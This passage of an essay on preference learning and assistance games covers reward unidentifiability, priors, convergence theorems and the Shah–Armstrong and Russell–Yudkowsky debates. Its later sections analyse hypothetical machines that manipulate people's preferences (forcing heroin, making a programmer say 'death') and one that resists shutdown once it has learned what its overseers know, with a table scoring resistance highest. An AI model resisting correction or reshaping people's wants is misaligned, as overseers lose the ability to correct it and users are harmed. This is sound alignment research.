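where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. As with a single choice, only the product of β and the rewards matters, so multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 changes nothing that the person does. No amount of behaviour can distinguish a person with strong desires who often slips from one with weak desires who rarely does.

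Rescaling a single reward function is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares it to stating rewards in dollars or cents, and converts rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Rescaling every reward function this way gives them equal ranges. The choice of scale becomes a problem when a machine averages several reward functions, as it would if the machine added an amount in dollars to another in cents.

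In the first two-flight example, the assistant saw the traveller choose the cheap flight once. It then assigned a probability of 0.77 to the thrifty traveller, who prefers the cheap flight by 2 units, and 0.23 to the hurried one, who prefers the direct flight by 1, so it recommended the cheap flight. Suppose the hurried traveller instead prefers the direct flight by 10 units and has a β of 0.1 rather than 1. The predicted choices and the probabilities stay the same, but the direct flight now has the higher expected utility by about 0.8 units (0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 2), so the assistant recommends it.

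The usual solution is to assume a value for β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a given β, noisily rational behaviour determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. One adds reward on entering a state and subtracts an amount on leaving that cancels it after discounting. The other shifts an action's reward between its possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Neither change rescales the reward function, so assuming β fixes the unit of utility.

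Using the same β for every hypothesis means measuring importance by how consistently people choose. This is a poor measure, because people are very consistent about trivial things that are easy to judge and waver over careers and medical treatment. Suppose 98% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake and only 60% prefer an answer with a medical warning that is hard to assess. With β = 1, the model assigns a utility gap of 3.9 to the spelling mistake and 0.4 to the warning. A reward model trained on those comparisons would treat spelling as nearly ten times as important.

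### Improbable hypotheses with huge stakes

Since loudness is probability multiplied by scale, a hypothesis with a tiny probability can determine the decision if its scale is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total happiness would double, so the policy is good under a theory that counts total happiness and bad under one that counts the average. If one unit of total happiness has the same weight as one unit of average happiness, the gain is about 12 billion times the loss. Someone would then have to support the policy even if they gave the total theory a probability of one in 10 billion.

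MacAskill and colleagues don't think this result refutes the comparison. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility dominated the expected value of the test until physicists did the calculations, and nobody would have responded by deciding that the end of the world was less bad. This is a good defence when the stakes are real, as they are for the guest with the allergy. It is weaker when an assistant assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its owner regarding a moved vase as a loss of 10 million units. If the 10 million comes only from how someone wrote the utility function, the assistant doesn't move the vase because of a choice of unit.

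Infinite stakes cause a worse problem than large finite ones. If one theory makes lying infinitely bad, giving it any positive probability makes the expected harm of a lie outweigh every finite benefit. If another theory makes telling the truth infinitely bad in the same situation, someone who gives both theories some probability can no longer compare the options by expected value. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ordinary decision theory has the same problem with infinite rewards and no fully satisfactory answer to it. Makins blames domination by large finite values on taking numbers directly from theories, and treats infinite values as a separate problem. Using the strength of a person's desires instead might help with both. Someone who imagines that lying is absolutely forbidden may still have only a moderate desire to avoid it, in which case no infinite number enters the calculation.

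The standard response is to bound utilities. If every utility function lies between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can change an option's expected value by at most one millionth. MacAskill and colleagues mention two drawbacks. A decision's value then depends on what has already happened, and the recommendations become strange near the bound. Suppose an assistant works for a rescue charity and values n lives saved at n/(n + 1,000). Saving the first 1,000 people is worth 0.5, but saving another 1,000 after the first 9,000 is worth only 0.009. With 9,000 people already safe, the assistant would also turn down a plan with a 90% chance of saving a million more and a 10% chance of losing the 9,000, because the plan is worth 0.899 and doing nothing is worth 0.9.

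Bounding the utilities doesn't fix the unit either. Fallenstein and Stiennon assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, but a designer can still halve one function and stay within those bounds. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 that uses the whole range carries slightly more weight in the expected utility than one with a probability of 0.99 that uses a hundredth of it. Requiring every function to use the whole range would prevent this, but that is the equal-range rule again, and it gives a person who barely cares about the outcome as much weight as one with a great deal to lose.

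## Does evidence from behaviour remove the influence of the prior?

Evidence from a person's behaviour may not outweigh a doubtful prior, though Bayesians often defend such priors by saying that evidence soon will. It did for the two assistants that started from phone users and from learners. Several theorems show that evidence outweighs the prior under conditions that hold for many problems in statistics but tend to fail for preferences.

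### Three convergence theorems

Joseph Doob proved a very general one in 1949. As Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, states it, the true parameter θ₀ comes from the machine's own prior, the observations come independently from the distribution that belongs to θ₀, and no two parameters share a distribution. Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around θ₀ as observations accumulate. The proof has three steps:

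- The machine's present estimate of any quantity equals the average of the estimates it might hold after the next observation. A sequence with this property, called a martingale, settles down to a limit under mild conditions.
- In an unlimited series of observations, the frequencies reveal the distribution that produced them.
- Each distribution belongs to only one parameter, so the frequencies also reveal θ₀, and the estimates settle on the truth.

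The "probability 1" in the theorem is measured by the prior itself. If a prior puts all its probability on one value, the theorem still holds, but the machine is wrong whenever the true value is different. Miller thinks this criticism misses the point, because a sensible prior does much better. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the values at which learning fails have a total volume of zero. But Miller concedes that the theorem can't be used to check whether a particular value is one of them, and *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also treats this as the theorem's major drawback. When the parameter has infinitely many dimensions, as a utility function over every possible future would, learning can fail on a very large set of values.

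David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) compared two observers who see the same evidence. If the second gives positive probability to every event to which the first does, the first is certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will merge. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition on the priors is also essentially necessary. Two assistants can fail it even if both consider every finite series of choices possible. If one is certain that a traveller picks the cheap flight 88% of the time, and the other is certain that the figure is 27%, each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so their forecasts never merge.

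The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes how fast the prior loses its influence. For a well-behaved model with a fixed number of parameters, and a prior that is smooth and positive around the true parameter values, the posterior approaches a bell curve whose centre and spread don't depend on the prior. The centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and with one parameter the variance is 1/(n·I), where n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information.

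For example, suppose a person repeatedly rates how much better one option is than another, with a normal error of variance 1. Two assistants have normal priors over the true gap, also with variance 1, centred on −2 and 2. After n ratings their estimates differ by 4/(n + 1), and each has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). After three ratings the estimates are 1 apart, twice the standard deviation of 0.5. After 99 ratings they are 0.04 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the disagreement is smaller than each assistant's uncertainty.

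### When the human model is wrong

Doob's theorem and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem both assume that the likelihood is correct. For a machine that learns preferences, the likelihood is its model of how people act on their preferences, so that model must be correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the three most common models, in which people are optimal, noisily rational, or noisily rational with an added preference for varied behaviour. The real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

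If the assistant's model of how the traveller chooses is wrong, more evidence can make its conclusions worse. Suppose the traveller from the first example is thrifty, but the booking site preselects the expensive direct flight, and half the time the traveller accepts it without looking. The traveller then books the cheap flight 44% of the time, while the assistant expects 88% from a thrifty traveller and 27% from a hurried one. Neither figure matches 44%, but 27% is closer. Each booking multiplies the odds in favour of "hurried" by about 1.6 on average, so 20 bookings multiply them by roughly 19,000. The assistant will then be almost certain of the wrong answer, starting from nearly any prior.

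Steinhardt and Evans explain why developers may not notice such errors. Machine learning is good at predicting observable signals but less helpful with a model's hidden variables, such as a person's preferences. In the booking example, a developer could see that 44% matches neither forecast and add a hypothesis that predicts 44% exactly, but that hypothesis might still be wrong about what the traveller wants.

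### Odds that never change

The third condition is that different hypotheses predict different observations. Let h₁ and h₂ be two accounts of a person and D everything the machine has observed. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other gives

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)].

If the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, the last factor is always 1, so the odds stay the same as in the prior however many observations the machine makes.

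The prior's influence can be hard to spot because the probabilities still change. Suppose h₁ starts at 0.3, h₂ at 0.1 and a third hypothesis at 0.6. If the evidence rules out the third, h₁ rises to 0.75 and h₂ to 0.25. The machine is now much more confident in h₁, but the odds of h₁ against h₂ are still 3 to 1. Evidence from behaviour can lead the machine to the right group of hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, but the prior determines how it divides its belief within that group.

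In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares theories of someone's preferences with theories of physics. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The choice between the two theories hardly matters, because an engineer would build the same satellite under either. But two accounts of someone's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still call for opposite actions. One reader gave the example of a person who drinks a lot of coffee. Such a person may like coffee, or may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it.

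Suppose making the coffee is worth 1 under the first account and −3 under the second, and that both accounts fit everything the person does equally well. An assistant whose prior gives the first account a probability of 0.8 values making the coffee at 0.2, so it makes it. With a probability of 0.7, the value is −0.2 and the assistant doesn't. Further observation of the person's behaviour would not change either assistant's probabilities or decision.

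Asking the person may not settle which of the two accounts is right, because an answer is also behaviour and both accounts can predict the same one. Someone who loves coffee might say they want to cut down because it sounds responsible. Asking helps only if the machine makes an assumption about how statements relate to preferences, namely that people who want to cut down say so more often than people who don't.

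### What different kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much each kind of data can reveal about a reward function. The results assume unlimited data and a correct human model, with a known β where one is needed, so they show what remains unknown under the best conditions. The paper treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function R into observations. The machine can't distinguish R from R′ if f(R) = f(R′). This ambiguity is harmless if f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′), where g(R) is whatever the machine needs to compute, such as the best policy.

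| Data about one environment | What Skalse and colleagues find it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| A noisily rational person's choices in every state | potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | only the rewards of steps that can't happen |
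| Error-free comparisons between such stretches | also the unit, and in some environments everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
| Choices between gambles over whole courses of behaviour | the unit, some potential shaping, and the rewards of steps that nobody can reach |

Potential shaping is the change described earlier that adds reward on entering a state and subtracts a matching amount on leaving. Surprisingly, the third and fourth rows show that people who make mistakes reveal more than people who don't, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the utility difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, the part of the human model that designers have least reason to trust.

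Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the environment where it learned, because the remaining reward functions all have the same best policy. The exception is error-free comparisons, which may reveal only a ranking of outcomes. A machine that faces chance events also needs information about how much better one outcome is than another, as in the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

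A new environment changes this. Suppose a hotel shuttle takes guests to the beach or to the museum with equal probability, and a guest's choices show that a ride is worth 1 to them on average. The beach could then be worth 1 + t and the museum 1 − t, for any t. At a second hotel, the shuttle goes to the beach 90% of the time, so a ride is worth

0.9·(1 + t) + 0.1·(1 − t) = 1 + 0.8t.

If t is 10, the ride is worth 9, and if t is −10, it is worth −7. The ride can have any value, depending on t, and the guest's choices at the first hotel give no evidence about t. Whether the assistant books the ride therefore depends on its prior. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: if actions have different effects in the new environment, then for any expected rewards we choose for those actions, some reward function produces them and still fits the old data perfectly.

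Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the guest's choices at the second hotel show that a ride there is worth 1.8, then t must be 1, so the beach is worth 2 and the museum 0. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each provides information the other doesn't, but they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment. The problem also disappears if the machine assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on what happens next, but only because this assumption gives zero probability to guests caring where the shuttle takes them.

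### A prior needs a rule for updating it

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion. He often heard the suggestion that an AI should pick a prior over human preferences and update it, but came to think such a prior is of little use. In his view, almost the whole problem lies in the rule that links what people do to what they want.

His example is a diner who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it and comes back for more. Normally this is good evidence that the diner likes the dish. It means little if the restaurant belongs to a mobster the diner owes money to, and there would be similar doubts if the owner were the diner's boss or child. If diners return with probability 0.8 when they like the dish and 0.1 when they don't, one return visit raises a prior of 0.5 that the diner likes it to 0.89. If fear of the owner makes both kinds of diner return with probability 0.9, the probability stays at 0.5.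 The prior and the behaviour are the same in both cases, and only the linking rule differs.

The assistance game's linking rule is that the human knows the reward function and acts on it rationally or with some noise. Armstrong thinks this is false of people, and that a machine using it will go wrong from almost any prior. A true rule would be that people have an imperfect impression of their own preferences and pursue them with various biases, but a machine can't use it until someone specifies the imperfections and biases. The rule would also have to define who counts as the human, so that the machine can't satisfy it by altering someone's brain. The machine needs a joint prior over reward functions and human policies, which Armstrong regards as essentially the same as the normative assumptions that the planner–reward theorem showed to be necessary.

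He is right about learning, but "of little use" goes too far. Before the machine has observed anything, it has no evidence to apply the linking rule to, so the prior over preferences alone determines what it does. A joint prior also contains a prior over preferences, so designers still have to choose one.

Statisticians have reached a similar view. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context*, argue that a prior makes sense only together with its likelihood. The published version, *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context* (2017), describes a tension. In theory, a prior expresses what one knows before deciding how to measure anything, but in practice nearly all the standard recipes, including uniform, Jeffreys, reference and maximum-entropy priors, are designed with some likelihood in mind. The paper concludes that one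 should judge a prior by its role in the whole analysis, including the predictions. In *Against Arianism 3* (2019), Simpson playfully treats the separation of priors from likelihoods as a heresy, and adds that the design of the experiment matters too.

In the noisily rational model, whether a prior describes weak or strong preferences depends on the rationality parameter β. Take a bell-shaped prior over the utility gap between two options, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. If β is 0.1, this prior makes it practically impossible that the person picks the better option more than 90% of the time. The probability rises to 27% if β is 1 and 91% if β is 10.

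### Would the machine rig its own learning?

Armstrong also worried that a machine might influence the evidence about people's preferences. Someone who has never taken heroin will normally refuse it, but will probably ask for more after being given some. A machine that treats requests as signs of preference could give people heroin, take their requests for more as confirmation that they want it, and then keep supplying it because that preference is easy to satisfy.

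Rohin Shah replied that an optimal player of an assistance game wouldn't plan this. The game fixes the reward function at the start, so the martingale property in Doob's proof applies, and the machine can't expect any of its own actions to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction.

Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.01 to the person really wanting heroin. Its human model implies that after a first dose, people who want it ask for more with probability 0.95, and people who don't ask with probability 0.05. Three requests would raise the machine's estimate from 0.01 to about 0.99. A planner that knew nearly everyone asks again, and whose only aim was to score well by this estimate, would have a reason to give the first dose. Shah distinguishes this case from an assistance game because the planner has information that the estimator lacks. A single machine that uses the same human model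 to plan and to estimate expects a request with probability of only 0.06. Its estimate would rise after a request and fall otherwise, but the average, weighted by probability, is still 0.01, so it has no reason to give heroin as a way of changing its estimate. If it gave a dose for some other reason, it could still draw the wrong conclusion from what followed.

Armstrong answered that a machine can cause the same harm without tricking any part of itself. Suppose it already knows that people refuse heroin beforehand and ask for it afterwards, and is committed to assuming that people know their own reward function. It must then explain both facts with one reward function, such as one that rewards people for avoiding heroin until they have had some and gives them a large reward for heroin after that. If this function becomes plausible enough, forcing heroin on someone becomes the best policy.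 The machine's behaviour then looks just like rigging, even though it has followed Bayes' rule throughout.

Shah and Armstrong disagreed less than it seemed. Shah claimed only that an optimal player won't rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, and he agreed that a bad prior or a bad model of the human could still lead to terrible behaviour. Armstrong agreed that rigging is impossible if the prior is over facts the machine can't influence, but he warned that some setups only appear to meet this condition. For example, a machine might start with even odds on whether it should make cake or cause death, and update on which word its programmer says. If death is easier to produce, the machine has a reason to make the programmer say "death".

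They also agreed that assistance games don't address which ways of changing a person's preferences are acceptable. Someone who dislikes strawberries might come to love them after a few tries. Most people would accept a machine that gently argued for trying strawberries, but not one that forced heroin on anybody, although both change what a person wants. With a single fixed reward function, the machine cannot represent this difference unless someone builds it into the rule for interpreting behaviour.

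### Can facts justify the prior at all?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that records of behaviour can't determine what a machine ought to pursue. Such records are facts, and David Hume observed that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be the case. A person who picks option A might be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or social conformity. They might also have misunderstood the options or be trying to influence the machine. Spizzirri holds that no amount of further behaviour can settle which explanation is correct. On this view, assuming that people have a utility function and estimating it from data still requires a step from facts to values, and so does choosing a prior over utility functions.

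Part of this is too strong, because more behaviour often can separate Spizzirri's explanations. A whim is unlikely to recur, a conformist may choose differently in private, and someone who misunderstood the options may switch after an explanation. These inferences need a model of human behaviour, as any inference from behaviour does, but they don't require deriving an "ought". "Most of our users want short answers" is a factual claim, and facts can support a probability for it. The "ought" comes from the decision to build a machine that serves what people want, which Russell states as a principle and doesn't try to derive from data.

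A narrower version of the objection still holds. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to quit, and a complete record of their behaviour doesn't determine which desire a machine should serve. Choosing between them requires a judgement about which desires count. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem supports this more precisely than Hume does, because it identifies the missing assumption. Spizzirri also doubts that a true utility function exists, since liberty, mercy and other values may have no common measure. If so, the machine's posterior has no correct value to converge on. But this is a reason to give the machine a richer description of people, such as Benavoli and colleagues' sets of utility functions, and a prior over those descriptions could still draw on facts.

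### Fully updated deference

The worry so far has been that evidence will leave the machine with the wrong beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different worry, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Under the off-switch theorem, an uncertain machine has a reason to let people stop it because they know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky points out that the machine can also learn what they know and then continue without deferring to them.

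Suppose the machine considers three utility functions equally probable. It achieves 10 if it optimises the right one and 0 if it optimises a wrong one. People left to themselves would achieve 6, since they know what they want but are less capable. Finding out which function is right reduces the result by 1.

| What the machine does | Expected value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Optimises its best guess now | 3.3 |
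| Lets people switch it off | 6 |
| Resists, learns which function is right, then optimises | 9 |

The machine accepts being switched off when it has only the first two options, but resists when the third is added. If the list contains the right function, people are better off because it resists. But suppose they want something that isn't on the list, and the best outcome by each listed function is worth nothing to them. The machine still expects 9, but they get 0 and can no longer correct the mistake.

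Making the machine's uncertainty permanent doesn't help. If it can't learn anything about the right utility function from people's behaviour, it has no reason to defer to that behaviour. Russell noted that once the machine can learn nothing more, it can act on the average of its hypotheses, and Yudkowsky points out that this amounts to having a fixed goal. If hypotheses predict the same behaviour, their relative weights in that average come from the prior alone.

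The writer Scott Alexander asked both sides about this for *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of the colour. When people try to stop it, it asks for their favourite colour and then goes ahead.

Stuart Russell replied that such a machine must have started with zero probability on everything except coloured paperclips, which no designer should allow. A machine with a weak prior would converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. He also treats "keep running and observe" as another action. If people might object to that action, the machine should propose it and let them decide, but he sees no problem if it is certain to be harmless. He adds that a machine with a slightly wrong utility function could still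 be very useful. If maximising that function gives people 99.9% of what the right one would, they are probably far better off than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to learn anything worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks every learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want but still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

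Russell's use of the 99.9% figure takes the point in dispute for granted. A utility function can be nearly right for almost every plan and still lead to disaster, because a machine that maximises it picks the highest-scoring plan. If the function is accurate for 999 plans out of 1,000 but greatly overrates a terrible one, the machine will choose the terrible one. The figure has to describe the outcome of maximising the function, which nobody can verify by checking how well the function fits ordinary behaviour. Alexander concludes that the two disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

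Some defenders of assistance games say that the problem of fully updated deference is just the problem of a bad prior. They argue that if the prior gives the right utility function positive probability and the machine reasons well, its refusal to shut down serves the people who want to shut it down. This is fair but incomplete. The machine's model of human behaviour must also be correct, and the prior must not give too much weight to another utility function that predicts the same behaviour as the right one.

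Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, takes the argument to show only that uncertainty about utility doesn't by itself keep a machine correctable once it has absorbed all the evidence. Many researchers had hoped that a correctable machine would spare them from finding a method that learns the right values from unlimited data. If the machine is correctable only because it is uncertain, they still need that method. Christiano thinks it remains very hard to find, even if the machine knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

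Christiano still sees room for optimism if that limit is far away. He says Russell believes that cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that the best prior anyone can write down is always good enough for the machines of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a short-term stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. Designers would have to replace the prior and the human model as the science improves, and each machine would have to let them. Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about preferences can't guarantee that.
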